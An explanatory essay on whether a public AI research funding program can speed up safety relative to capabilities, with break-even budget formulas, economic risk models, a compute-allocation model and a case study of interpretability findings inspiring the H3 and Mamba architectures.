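# Can a single public AI funding program achieve differential progress toward safety?

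## What would it mean for one public program to favor safety?

Differential progress toward safety means that a deliberate effort makes AI safety advance faster, relative to AI capabilities, than it otherwise would have. This matters to governments because many of them fund both stronger AI and safer AI from the same budget. A science ministry with 100 million dollars a year for AI might give 40 million to engineers who design chips that cut the cost of training a model, and 60 million to researchers who study how models fail. The chips would let every developer, including those who ignore the ministry's safety research, train a stronger model for the same money. Whether the ministry makes AI safer on balance depends on how much each grant speeds up safety and capabilities, which can't be determined from the budget split alone.

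The chip work is capability research, which makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same more cheaply. Safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm at a given level of capability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes the goal of safety research as making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". One example is anomaly detection, which lets a system flag inputs unlike anything in its training data so that a person can step in.

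Safety research includes several branches. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a trained model and why it produces its outputs. They might look for an internal signal that appears when the model recognizes that it is being tested. Alignment training changes the model so that it uses its capabilities in line with human intentions, for example by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Safeguards are measures that reduce the harm a deployed model can do, such as monitoring, access limits and filters that block requests for help with a biological weapon.

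Some of these branches overlap with capability research. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) that users prefer smarter models, so training a model on user preferences can make it more capable in general. This is a spillover, which happens when safety research advances capabilities or capability research advances safety. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, is an example of the second kind because it makes models both more accurate and more robust.

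### From dangerous technologies to the order of arrival

Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* traces the idea of speeding up protective technology to the Mohists of China's Warring States era, who spread knowledge of siege defense to make aggressive war impractical. The modern term, "differential technological development", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he doubts that bans will work, because somebody will probably build any technology with large commercial potential, and with some technologies a single breach could be fatal. But he thinks people can influence how fast technologies develop and in what order. He therefore proposes slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For instance, defenses against self-replicating nanomachines should be in place before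 many independent powers can build the machines. On this view, work that helps offense and defense equally is neutral for security, unless a responsible country does it and so extends its lead.

The same paper lists superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth hastening, because it could help against other dangers. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspects that few people would class it that way today. Public worry has shifted from nanotechnology in 2002 to AI now. The definition barely changed in that time, so applying it evidently takes a lot of judgment.

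Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) describe *Differential technology development*, written two decades after Bostrom's work, as the first academic article to set out the principle in full. They put less weight on sorting technologies into good and bad and more on how technologies affect one another. The principle calls for "leveraging risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing". Safety technologies modify the risky technology, as carbon capture does at a power plant. Defensive technologies limit the damage without modifying the risky technology. Substitutes deliver the same benefit at less risk, as solar power does. Within AI, alignment training is a safety technology, screening DNA orders for pathogens is a defensive one, and a new kind of model with provable safety would be a substitute for current models.

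The principle applies only if people can anticipate what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues found that both are sometimes possible, and they named government research funding as one place to apply the idea. The peer-reviewed version, retitled *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), has the same two conditions. Fist, Burga and Hwang, in *Preparing for Launch*, then applied the principle to the order in which AI capabilities arrive. Both attackers and defenders can use AI that finds software flaws, so a lot depends on who gets it first.

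None of this amounts to slowing AI overall, which would delay the protective uses too. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) has a simple model of the problem. Large organizations hold the newest technology, small ones trail by $T$ years, and technology improves at a rate $g$ each year. If $s$ and $o$ are the shares of technology that serve defense and offense, the ratio of defensive to offensive capability is

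$$\frac{s}{o}(1+g)^T.$$

With a lag of 20 years, growth of 2% a year multiplies $s/o$ by 1.49, and growth of 3% multiplies it by 1.81. Faster science favors defense here even if most inventions suit attackers. But this result depends on the lag, and it disappears if AI gives small organizations everything that large ones have. Casper and Mindermann report estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the frontier by only 3 to 12 months. The model is a good reason not to assume that slower is safer, but a weak argument for speeding up AI in particular. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests a middle course of delaying all the risky technologies together, so that delaying AI does not mean the others arrive first, and funding AI safety and biosafety in the meantime, though it acknowledges that the necessary coordination may be hard to achieve.

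Spending more on safety doesn't guarantee differential progress, since a ministry can double its safety budget and triple its chip budget in the same year. Fist and colleagues also object that the original principle accounts for the risks of new technology but not its benefits, so a ministry could favor safety and still give up more than it gains. They cite a list of achievable medical technologies that would together save about 3.6 million lives a year.

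### What counts as a single program

A mixed program is any public program, agency or appropriation that funds both capability and safety research. The term covers four quite different arrangements.

1. One agency runs separate programs, as Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency does with a line on cheaper AI computing and a line on safety. Each line can meet its own goals while nobody adds up the combined effect.

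2. One appropriation contains a set-aside, a fixed share that may go to only one purpose. The Human Genome Project gave 5% of its resources to research on ethical, legal and social implications. Fist and colleagues credit that research with helping to win legal protection against genetic discrimination in health insurance. A set-aside protects its own slice of the money and places no condition on how anyone spends the rest.

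3. One grant call asks every applicant to serve both aims. A call for reliable AI agents, systems that plan and act with little human oversight, would be of this kind. Doubts about reliability and security are a leading bottleneck to the adoption of agents, according to Casper and Mindermann, so a successful project would remove a hazard and speed up the spread of agents at the same time. No line in the accounts separates the two.

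4. One central project builds advanced AI for the state. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a version that several states would share. It would restrict training by today's methods, aim first for provably safe models on par with existing ones, and stop building if the proof failed. The proposal admits that safer methods could be slow to develop. It also admits that those methods, once released, could make the largest existing models much more capable.

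Unlike a grant-maker, a central project can decide what to publish, when to deploy and perhaps what everyone else may train. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* warns against banning all frontier work outside the project, because that would also stop useful tools such as AI for forecasting. Under its alternative, the project would have a monopoly only on large training runs aimed at automating AI research or at other potentially catastrophic technologies. Governments would encourage helpful capabilities with grants, prizes and advance purchase commitments.

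### Three tests of success

Under the share test, a program favors safety if safety gets a large enough part of the spending, which anyone with the accounts can check. Fist and colleagues estimate that technical research on AI misuse and misalignment makes up around 2% of AI papers and receives roughly $100 million a year. A ministry that gives safety 60% looks generous by comparison. But spending is only an input to progress. The smallest safety share that yields differential progress, the break-even share, depends among other things on how strongly each kind of research spills over into the other.

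Under the pace test, a program favors safety if safety grows faster relative to capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to measure a method's effect on a safety metric and on general capabilities, and to show that the balance between the two improved. In their example, which uses the ImageNet image-recognition benchmark, more accurate models tend to be better at anomaly detection. A method that raises both along the usual trend therefore makes a model no safer than it would have been by default, while one that improves anomaly detection at the same accuracy does make it safer. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) sets a related ideal in which capability and safety advance together along a 45-degree line, but the two axes of any such line have no common unit. Safety is also harder to measure than capability, which *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests may make it harder to speed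 up.

Under the arrival test, a program favors safety if the risk is lower when a dangerous capability arrives. This is the closest of the tests to Bostrom's original concern. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) helps to separate it from the pace test. The gap between capability and control widens when

$$\frac{dC_{\rm AI}}{dt} > \frac{dC_{\rm control}}{dt},$$

which is a matter of pace. A timing mismatch exists when $\tau_{\rm AI} < \tau_{\rm response}$, where $\tau_{\rm AI}$ is the usual interval between important capability changes reaching deployment and $\tau_{\rm response}$ is the time it takes to assess those changes and respond adequately. A mismatch does not imply a widening gap. Safety can gain ground every year and still come too late, because it started far behind. A mismatch does not prove danger either, since existing restrictions may already cover the new capability.

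Fist and colleagues use the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first evidence of a capability and its wide availability. A program can do well on the arrival test by lengthening that buffer or by getting defenses ready within it. This is a high standard, though. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) expresses pessimism about relying on defensive technology alone because the defenses would have to work in every relevant domain, against every weapon of mass destruction.

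The ministry from the opening can pass the share test and fail the arrival test. Suppose that without its money, a model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen would appear in 2032, and dependable safeguards against that use would be ready in 2031. The safety grants bring the safeguards forward one year, to 2030, but the cheaper chips bring the model forward three years, to 2029. Although 60% of the money went to safety, the program creates a year in which the model exists without dependable safeguards.

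Cheaper computing might partly offset this. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that the largest investors stay ahead as costs fall, and may be able to use their stronger models to defend against the models that spread to others. Whether that works depends on how much a field favors attackers. The outlook is poor for biosecurity, where a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that attackers already have the advantage and expects that AI may increase it.

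All three tests need a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the program. A different baseline reverses the verdict on the same ministry. Suppose companies would have developed the cheaper chips anyway, so the dangerous model arrives in 2029 regardless, but the safeguards would have come only in 2033 without public money. The program then cuts the exposure from four years to one. The two cases differ in additionality, the research that happens only because the government spent the money. Private investment in generative AI came to 33.9 billion dollars in 2024, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Spending 40 million on chips may change nothing next to that sum, but it may change a good deal if it pays for a design that no company would have developed.

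Even the seemingly simple share test has this problem. If the ministry's safety grants replace money that a charity was about to spend, the public accounts overstate how much the program added to safety funding.

### Can a funder know which research helps safety?

The main objection to the principle is that nobody can predict which research will help which side. Sandberg gives the example of Pyotr Ufimtsev, who worked in the Soviet Union in the 1960s on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials saw no significant military or economic value in the work, and military censors let him publish it openly. American engineers translated it and used it for the stealth bomber. Fist and colleagues give examples from AI. Google studied language to improve its search results, and that work led to the transformer, the design behind almost all frontier models. The chips that train those models descend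 from video game hardware, which a funder 25 years ago would have had little reason to classify as AI capabilities research.

Nielsen goes further and argues that informed people disagree even about technologies whose workings they understand. A missile shield, which looks defensive, also protects a country from retaliation and so may tempt it to strike first. Some people see geoengineering as a climate remedy, and others see it as a reckless danger. Nielsen worries that funders in particular could inadvertently create more problems than they solve. This worry is realistic for AI, since a tool that finds software flaws for defenders also finds them for attackers.

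The usual reply is that a funder needs only to be right on average. Say that a correct choice brings a benefit $b$, a wrong one does harm $h$, and the funder is right with probability $p$. The portfolio does more good than harm when

$$p > \frac{h}{b+h}.$$

If a mistake does as much harm as a success does good, a funder must be right more than half the time to do net good. If a mistake does three times as much harm, the funder must be right more than 75% of the time. Sandberg gives some reasons to think funders can do better than chance. Foresight is easier when the risk follows from a defining feature of the technology, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. Long before anyone built nuclear weapons, people could tell they would be more destructive than conventional ones, because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. Sandberg also notes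 that a helpful project needs only one willing funder, so it can go ahead even if all the others misjudge it.

This reply is weaker for a single public program than for funders as a group. Independent mistakes tend to cancel out across many funders, but a program with one set of rules can make the same mistake in every grant, for instance by counting all training on user preferences as safety research. Sandberg's point about the one willing funder also assumes many separate judges. Sandberg concedes that general-purpose technologies are especially hard to judge in advance, and AI is among the most general.

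Nielsen advises re-evaluating regularly and taking independent judgments from diverse sources. A ministry could build that into its grants with stage gates, releasing further money only if researchers have reached stated results. Even a ministry with a mediocre record of prediction could then drop bad projects before they grow, provided that early results reveal which ones are bad. The objection is therefore strongest against a ministry that commits all its money at the start, and against research whose harm shows only after publication, as Ufimtsev's did.

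## What share of a mixed budget must go to safety?

A ministry can estimate the break-even share for safety if it can tell its safety grants from its capability grants and knows roughly how much each kind spills over. Let $K$ and $S$ be the world's yearly spending on capability and safety research, and let $r = K/S$. The program spends $B$ and gives safety a share $s$. Each dollar of its safety research also advances capabilities as much as $\varphi$ dollars of capability research would, and each dollar of its capability research also advances safety as much as $\psi$ dollars of safety research would.

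The program therefore adds $B[s+\psi(1-s)]$ to safety and $B[(1-s)+\varphi s]$ to capabilities. It passes the pace test if it makes safety grow by a larger proportion than capabilities:

$$\frac{B[s+\psi(1-s)]}{S} > \frac{B[(1-s)+\varphi s]}{K}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $K/B$ and collecting the terms in $s$ gives

$$s > \frac{1-r\psi}{r(1-\psi)+1-\varphi}.$$

The program's budget $B$ cancels, so the break-even share is the same for a small program and a large one. Without spillovers, it is $1/(r+1)$, which is safety's existing share of world spending. If the world spends 0.1% of its AI research money on safety, a program that spends 1% on safety raises safety's share, even though 99% of the new money goes to capabilities.

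### A worked example

The round numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose the world spends \$400 billion a year on capability research and \$0.5 billion on safety research, so $r$ is 800. The program spends \$1 billion. Its capability grants do nothing for safety ($\psi = 0$), and each dollar of its safety grants advances capabilities as much as 50 cents of capability funding would ($\varphi = 0.5$). The break-even share is then $1/800.5$, or about 0.125%. The ministry could therefore spend \$1.25 million on safety and the other \$998.75 million on chips and still break even, because each amount adds about 0.25% to the world's research in its field.

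The result is very different if the ministry compares its program with public research alone. It might do so, for instance, if it thinks companies keep most of what they learn to themselves. If public funders spend equal amounts on the two kinds of research, $r$ is 1 and the break-even share is 67%.

| Capability dollars per safety dollar ($r$) | $\varphi = 0$ | $\varphi = 0.5$ | $\varphi = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
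| 800 | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.13% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 100% |

The choice of yardstick thus changes the break-even share by a factor of more than 500, while ordinary spillover has little effect unless the two kinds of spending are close to equal. With $r$ at 800, even a spillover of $\varphi = 50$ raises the break-even share only to 0.13%, although safety research would then be a far better way to advance capabilities than capability research itself.

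Very large spillovers from safety research to capabilities could cancel out the program's safety gains. If the program spends 20% of its budget on safety, that \$200 million adds 40% to a year of the world's safety research, the equivalent of 4.8 months' work. To cancel that out, the program would have to bring the capability frontier forward by about 4.8 months. Its chip grants contribute less than a day of this, so nearly all of it would have to come from the safety research, which requires a $\varphi$ of about 796.

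No ordinary collection of grants would have an average spillover that high, but a single technique might. If a safety grant produced a training method that every developer adopted and that brought the frontier forward by a year, the program would fail the test no matter how harmless its other grants were. In expectation, the ministry breaks even when it thinks the chance of producing such a method is 40%. Only acceleration the program causes counts, so if a company would have found the method two months later, the program has added two months of acceleration.

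The ministry would learn little from estimating the average spillover of its safety grants precisely. It would learn more by looking for the few projects that could change how everyone trains models. Small programs have less room for error here. If the same program gave safety only 1%, it would still pass comfortably on average spillover, but a technique that brought the frontier forward by a week would make it fail.

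### Does the test ask too little?

If $\psi$ exceeds $1/r$, here 0.125%, the numerator turns negative and every budget passes, including one that funds only chips. This happens when every 800 dollars of capability research produces more than one dollar's worth of safety progress, which is a low threshold given that pretraining alone makes models more robust.

This looks like a license for chip grants, but it comes from inconsistent bookkeeping. If every 800 dollars of capability research yields a dollar's worth of safety, the world's \$400 billion already yields \$500 million worth a year, as much as the whole safety field. The ministry should then compare its program with \$1 billion of yearly safety progress instead of \$0.5 billion. Counting the existing spillovers on both sides changes the condition to

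$$\frac{s+\psi(1-s)}{S+\psi K} > \frac{(1-s)+\varphi s}{K+\varphi S}.$$

As long as $\varphi\psi < 1$, both spillover terms cancel and leave $s > S/(K+S)$. A program whose grants spill over as much as everyone else's only has to spend a larger share of its budget on safety than the rest of the world does. The same correction lowers the 67% for public research to 50%. Spillover changes this threshold only if the program's grants differ from typical ones, either because its capability research helps safety unusually well or because its safety research is unusually useful for building stronger models. This is another reason to worry more about exceptional techniques than about average ones.

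Equal proportional growth is also a lenient standard. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, an economic model that formalizes Bostrom's idea, writes the yearly risk of catastrophe as

$$\delta = \bar\delta\, C^{\epsilon} H^{-\beta},$$

where $C$ is consumption, along with the risky technology behind it, and $H$ is safety goods, such as pollution controls or laboratory protection. The exponents $\epsilon$ and $\beta$ measure how strongly each one affects risk. If both grow at the rate $g$, risk grows at $(\epsilon-\beta)g$. When $\epsilon$ is larger than $\beta$, safety can keep pace with capabilities forever while the world gets more dangerous every year. Aschenbrenner shows this for an economy that always gives the same fraction of its workers and scientists to safety. Both sectors end up growing equally fast, and the risk either falls toward zero or rises without limit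 depending on which exponent is larger. A permanent set-aside would have the same weakness.

In the ministry's case, $C$ is capabilities and $H$ is safety research. Safety must now grow $\epsilon/\beta$ times as fast as capabilities, so $r\beta/\epsilon$ replaces $r$ in the break-even formula. If capabilities raise risk twice as strongly as safety lowers it, the break-even share in the worked example doubles to 0.25%, which is still tiny. Against public research alone, the share rises from 67% to 100%, so a program that funded only safety research would just break even.

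The formula also treats every safety dollar as equally productive, although the people who can do the work are scarce. In Aschenbrenner's model, society divides a limited pool of scientists between the two sectors, and doubling the number in one sector may less than double its output. This effect is negligible for capability research, which the program expands by only 0.2%, but it matters for safety research, which grows by 40%. If progress rises with the square root of spending, that 40% produces only 18% more progress, and the maximum acceptable acceleration falls from 4.8 months to 2.2.

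Scarcity could be worse than that, because safety grants that only raise the salaries of existing researchers produce no progress. But grants that draw people out of capability teams slow capabilities down, which would make $\varphi$ negative. The break-even share also depends on additionality. If half the safety money replaces grants that a charity would have made, the share doubles to 0.25% on the world yardstick and rises to 80% on the public one.

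None of these corrections makes the threshold hard to meet while $r$ is 800, because the threshold compares a program with world spending, and the world spends so little on safety.

### How much safety is worth buying?

Economists have instead asked how much a society would want to spend on safety. Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, found that as people get richer, the value of staying alive can rise faster than consumption, so society comes to prefer safety over growth. In the simplest version, which NBER (2013) summarizes, research is like Russian roulette, and a rich enough decision maker may stop it because the possible gain in consumption no longer justifies the risk of disaster. In a richer version, inventors choose between ordinary and life-saving technologies and shift toward the latter. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* cites the rising share of spending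 on health and the sharp increase in alternative energy research as signs of this shift. It also notes that growth isn't harmful in itself in Jones's fuller model, where it only competes with safety for the same inventors. In Aschenbrenner's model, by contrast, a larger economy can be more dangerous.

These models have led to an argument for speeding everything up, which a ministry might want to use. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts from state risk, which accumulates for as long as the world stays at a dangerous level of technology. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each level and makes people rich enough to pay for safety sooner. The yearly risk therefore rises and then falls, and passing the peak quickly reduces the total. The 2025 revision concludes that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero, because stagnation isn't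 safe once any risky technology exists.

As it stands, this argument does not justify a mixed program, because its result holds only if everything that affects risk speeds up together. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, yearly risk is $A_t x_t$, where $A_t=(1+t)^k$ is technology and $x_t = (1+t)^{-2}$ reflects policies and safety tools that improve independently of $A_t$. If $k$ is below 1, total risk over all time is finite and humanity may survive. If technology speeds up so that $k$ exceeds 1 while $x_t$ stays the same, total risk becomes infinite and catastrophe is certain. Chip grants are this kind of acceleration unless another part of the program speeds up safety too.

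The argument is also weaker if the danger comes from taking each new step (transition risk) rather than from staying at a given level. If the risk of each step doesn't depend on how fast it comes, moving faster doesn't change the total risk.

Society may not buy more safety as it gets richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a planner who weighs consumption against safety optimally, and they acknowledge that bad policy could reduce or overturn the benefit of acceleration. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) says this could happen with AI if countries fail to coordinate, or if AI systems' values become fixed before anyone realizes how much risk growth is creating. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter on Aschenbrenner's draft also questioned its timescale, asking why the graphs span hundreds of years when people who discuss AI risk mostly think in terms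 of 20 to 100. A safety response that comes with rising incomes over a century would be far too slow for a ministry that expects dangerous models in 2032.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, puts numbers on the question. Let $x$ be the share of GDP that goes to reducing the risk. The best choice satisfies

$$\frac{x}{1-x} = \eta \times \delta \times v.$$

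Here $\eta$ is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%, $\delta$ is the risk itself, and $v$ is the value of a person's remaining life as a multiple of yearly consumption. American agencies value a life at about \$10 million, which makes $v$ about 180. With a 1% risk and an $\eta$ of only 0.01, the right side is 1.8%.

The full calculation gives much larger numbers. In Jones's baseline, there is a 1% risk of extinction, realized after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The optimal share is then 15.8% of GDP per year, without counting any benefit to future generations. Since all of these inputs are uncertain, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. The average optimum was 8.1% of GDP, and the optimum was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in 33%, mostly because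 the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

One percent of American GDP is roughly \$300 billion, or 600 times the safety spending in the worked example. A program can therefore pass the break-even test and still leave safety research far below the level that a purely self-interested public should want, at least in the two thirds of runs where spending is worthwhile. Spending isn't worthwhile in the other third, which is a reason to find out whether the safety research works before scaling it up.

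Jones's model also provides an uncertain value for $\beta$. In his scenarios, 1% more spending typically lowers risk by about 0.2%. If capabilities raise risk one for one and safety lowers it at that rate, the break-even share in the worked example is 0.62%, and no split passes against public research alone. But his figure applies when a country already spends several percent of its GDP on the problem, and it may be quite different at today's level of spending.

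### A model of one lab's computing

The growth models treat safety as one sector of an economy over decades. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a single AI lab over about a year and a half and includes capability spillover explicitly. At the start, the lab devotes 50% of its computing to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. With this split, the lab takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates coding to one that outperforms top human experts. The danger during that time is that humans permanently lose control of AI.

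$r$ is 10 when measured by this lab's research computing instead of the world's money. Gan tests a spillover in which each unit of safety computing also does a fifth of a unit's worth of capability research. With that spillover, safety's break-even share of any extra research computing would be about 9%.

Safety knowledge is a stock in this model, meaning that it builds up and keeps working. With $F$ for the level of capability and $Z$ for accumulated safety knowledge, the risk at any moment is

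$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-Z}.$$

Here $h$ is the risk from each month that the lab operates a model of a given capability, and $k$ is the risk from each step to a stronger model. Adding $\log 2$ to $Z$ halves all later risk of both kinds. Knowledge gained in the first month therefore reduces risk over the next 17 months, while there is almost no later risk to reduce if the lab gains it in the last month. Taking computing from customers also deprives them of less early on, when the lab has fewer chips and its models are less useful.

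Returns to safety computing diminish quickly. Gan assumes that half of the usual safety learning needs no dedicated computing, because the lab learns from watching its deployed models. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth.

A regulator decides how the lab must split its computing. It wants to minimize the probability of catastrophe, but customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received over the 18 months, and no capability may arrive more than 12 months late. Without intervention, the probability of catastrophe is 75%. A constant safety share of 14.8%, the highest that keeps customers' losses within the limit, lowers it to 58%. Using more of the safety computing early lowers it to 51%, with the same loss to customers and no delay to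 any capability. Under this schedule, safety's share of all computing starts at more than a third and drops back to 5% once the lab is halfway to the final level of capability.

Gan calls these figures a conditional scenario built from risk judgments, so they are not forecasts. The 75% risk and the judgment that a safety regime would cut it to 40% both come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan interprets that regime as a 12-month pause and works backward to find how productive safety research must be. If the pause would cut the risk only to 50%, the best early schedule would leave a 58% risk instead of 51%. If the starting risk is 25%, the early schedule cuts it to 14%.

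The results depend heavily on how well safety research works and on whether the danger ends. If safety research is a quarter as productive as assumed, a constant safety share of 14.5% lowers the risk from 97.9% to 96.8%. If the danger persists in full after the 18 months, the same share leaves a risk of over 99%.

Gan also considers a regulator who must commit to a constant split before knowing how safety research works. There are 13 possible versions, which differ, for example, in how productive the research is and whether it also advances capabilities. For each one, Gan calculates the regret, which is how much higher the probability of catastrophe is under the committed split than under the best split for a regulator who knew the truth. If all the computing that capability research frees up at the end can go to customers, the largest regret is 5.90 percentage points. Knowing in advance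 whether safety research spills over into capabilities would reduce it to zero, but knowing whether safety research is weak would not reduce it at all.

Spillover by itself raises the risk only from 58.05% to 58.68%. When safety research also advances capabilities, customers get better models sooner and lose less than the regulator expected. An informed regulator would respond by requiring more safety research, and the regret comes from missing that opportunity after committing to a split. Gan also assumes that the regulator can learn about spillover for free and without error, so the 5.90 points are an upper limit on what an imperfect study could be worth in this exercise.

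### What carries over to a public funder

The case for early spending carries over best, because it depends mainly on safety knowledge protecting whatever comes after it. A ministry that plans to spend \$600 million on safety over six years has reason to spend more than half of it in the first three, if enough researchers are available and their results still apply to later models.

The growth models imply the opposite timing, with more safety spending as society gets richer. Gan traces the difference to three assumptions: customers' losses count the same at every date, the danger ends with the 18 months, and safety learning depends on safety's share of the computing, not the amount. A ministry could reasonably reject the last assumption, because a fixed grant will buy more computing in later years. Researchers may also learn more once they have stronger models to study. In Gan's model, waiting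 could make sense only if stronger models made safety research more than three times as productive over the 18 months.

The size of the effect does not apply to the ministry. Gan's regulator controls all of a frontier lab's computing and moves almost a tenth of it into safety even under the constant split. A tenth of the \$400 billion in the worked example would be \$40 billion, 200 times the ministry's safety grants. The regulator can also slow the frontier by taking computing away from capability research, while a ministry that only makes grants has no comparable way to slow it.

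A ministry has no quota of customer services to use up either, so the 5.90 points do not measure what it would gain from studying spillover. Its own reason to study spillover is that a rare technique can move the whole frontier. Gan tests only a fixed spillover of one fifth, which never produces such a technique.

Finally, the lab in the model has no aims of its own and does what the regulator requires, and its rival appears only as the 12-month deadline. Real companies can cut their own safety spending when the state spends more, or use public results to move faster. In the race model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), giving every firm more resources always speeds up the expected arrival of advanced AI but can either raise or lower the risk. The break-even formula also leaves out these reactions. If companies cut their own safety spending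 by 90 cents for each public safety dollar, the ministry in the worked example would need to give safety about ten times the share, or 1.2% of its budget.

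## Does interpretability research speed up AI capabilities?

The biggest threat to a mixed program is a single safety grant that changes how everyone builds models. An interpretability grant is an obvious candidate, because engineers who understand a model better may be able to improve it. This could happen in three ways. A finding about how models work can inspire a new architecture (the basic design of the network). An interpretability tool can help engineers work out why a training run is going wrong. General knowledge of what happens inside models can improve researchers' judgment about what to try next, even if they never use a specific finding or tool. The evidence is best for new architectures, because researchers who design one usually cite the work that inspired it.

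### Induction heads and H3

The best documented case begins with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They wanted to reverse engineer language models so that people could deal with safety problems more systematically and anticipate those of stronger models. They studied transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Transformers have components called attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones.

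An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. If the unfamiliar name "Orla Venn" comes up once, an induction head makes "Venn" more likely the next time "Orla" appears. This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head records at each token which token came before it, so "Venn" is marked as following "Orla". When "Orla" comes up again, the later head uses that mark to attend to "Venn" and raise its probability. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones.

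Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads produce most of a model's in-context learning, its ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They followed 34 transformers through training and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed early in training, just as in-context learning suddenly improved. When the researchers altered the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, in-context learning improved at that time instead. Switching off the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but the evidence for large models is only correlational.

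Nine months later, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used this work to look for a cheaper alternative to attention. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A state space model instead keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it with each token:

$$x_i = A x_{i-1} + B u_i,$$

where $u_i$ is the new token and $x_i$ is the summary. This is much cheaper for long texts, but state space models were worse than transformers at predicting language.

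To find out why, Fu and colleagues used two tests that Olsson and colleagues had linked to in-context learning. In the induction head test, a special symbol appears in the middle of a 30-token sequence and again at the end, and the model has to produce the token that followed it the first time. In the associative recall test, the model sees pairs of letters and digits and has to give the digit paired with a given letter. Transformers solved both tests, but two existing state space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces (GSS), did not. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models lacked the ability to remember what came after a particular event or to compare tokens across a sequence.

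They designed a new layer, H3, to supply both. As in attention, it turns the input into three signals, $Q$, $K$ and $V$. It then computes

$$Q \odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\mathrm{diag}}\big(\mathrm{SSM}_{\mathrm{shift}}(K) \odot V\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two signals element by element. The shift model holds the most recent tokens, so multiplying its output by $V$ can let a digit through only if the right letter came just before it. The diagonal model stores that digit for the rest of the text. Multiplying by $Q$ releases it when the letter appears again.

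The table shows how the designs did on the two tests and on ordinary web text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. The models in the perplexity columns all had about 125 million parameters and the same training.

| Layer | Induction head test | Associative recall test | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
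| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | – |
| GSS | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | – |

H3 alone nearly matched the transformer, and a hybrid of H3 and two attention layers beat it. Fu and colleagues then trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters. The largest averaged 56.8% on SuperGLUE, a set of language understanding tests, compared with 54.6% for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size. Another group had trained GPT-Neo, so differences in training could explain part of this gap. A hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar transformer.

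### What later models took from H3

*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) generalized H3 and used harder versions of the recall tests to guide the design of its model, Hyena, which matched a transformer's perplexity at 335 million parameters with 20% less training computation. A saving of that size would matter if it held for frontier models. If the computation needed for a given result halves every year, for instance, a 20% saving equals almost four months of progress, close to the 4.8 months that the ministry in the worked example could accept.

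The saving probably did not hold even at small scale. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) trained 17 models and found that H3, Hyena and similar designs trailed a strong transformer by up to 2.1 points of perplexity. On average, 82% of the gap came from tokens that repeat something mentioned earlier in the text. A transformer with 70 million parameters did better on these tokens than a Hyena model 20 times its size. The recall tests had been too easy, with one question per sequence and a tiny vocabulary. Interpretability research had rightly drawn attention to recall, but the resulting tests made the new architectures look better than they were.

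Gu and Dao (2023) continued this line of work with Mamba, which simplifies H3's design and adds a selection mechanism. Earlier state space models updated their summary by the same rule for every token, but Mamba's rule depends on the token, so the model can keep relevant information and discard the rest. Gu and Dao name the induction head task as one of two synthetic tasks that motivated this idea. Their 3-billion-parameter model matched transformers twice its size and generated text five times as fast as transformers of similar size.

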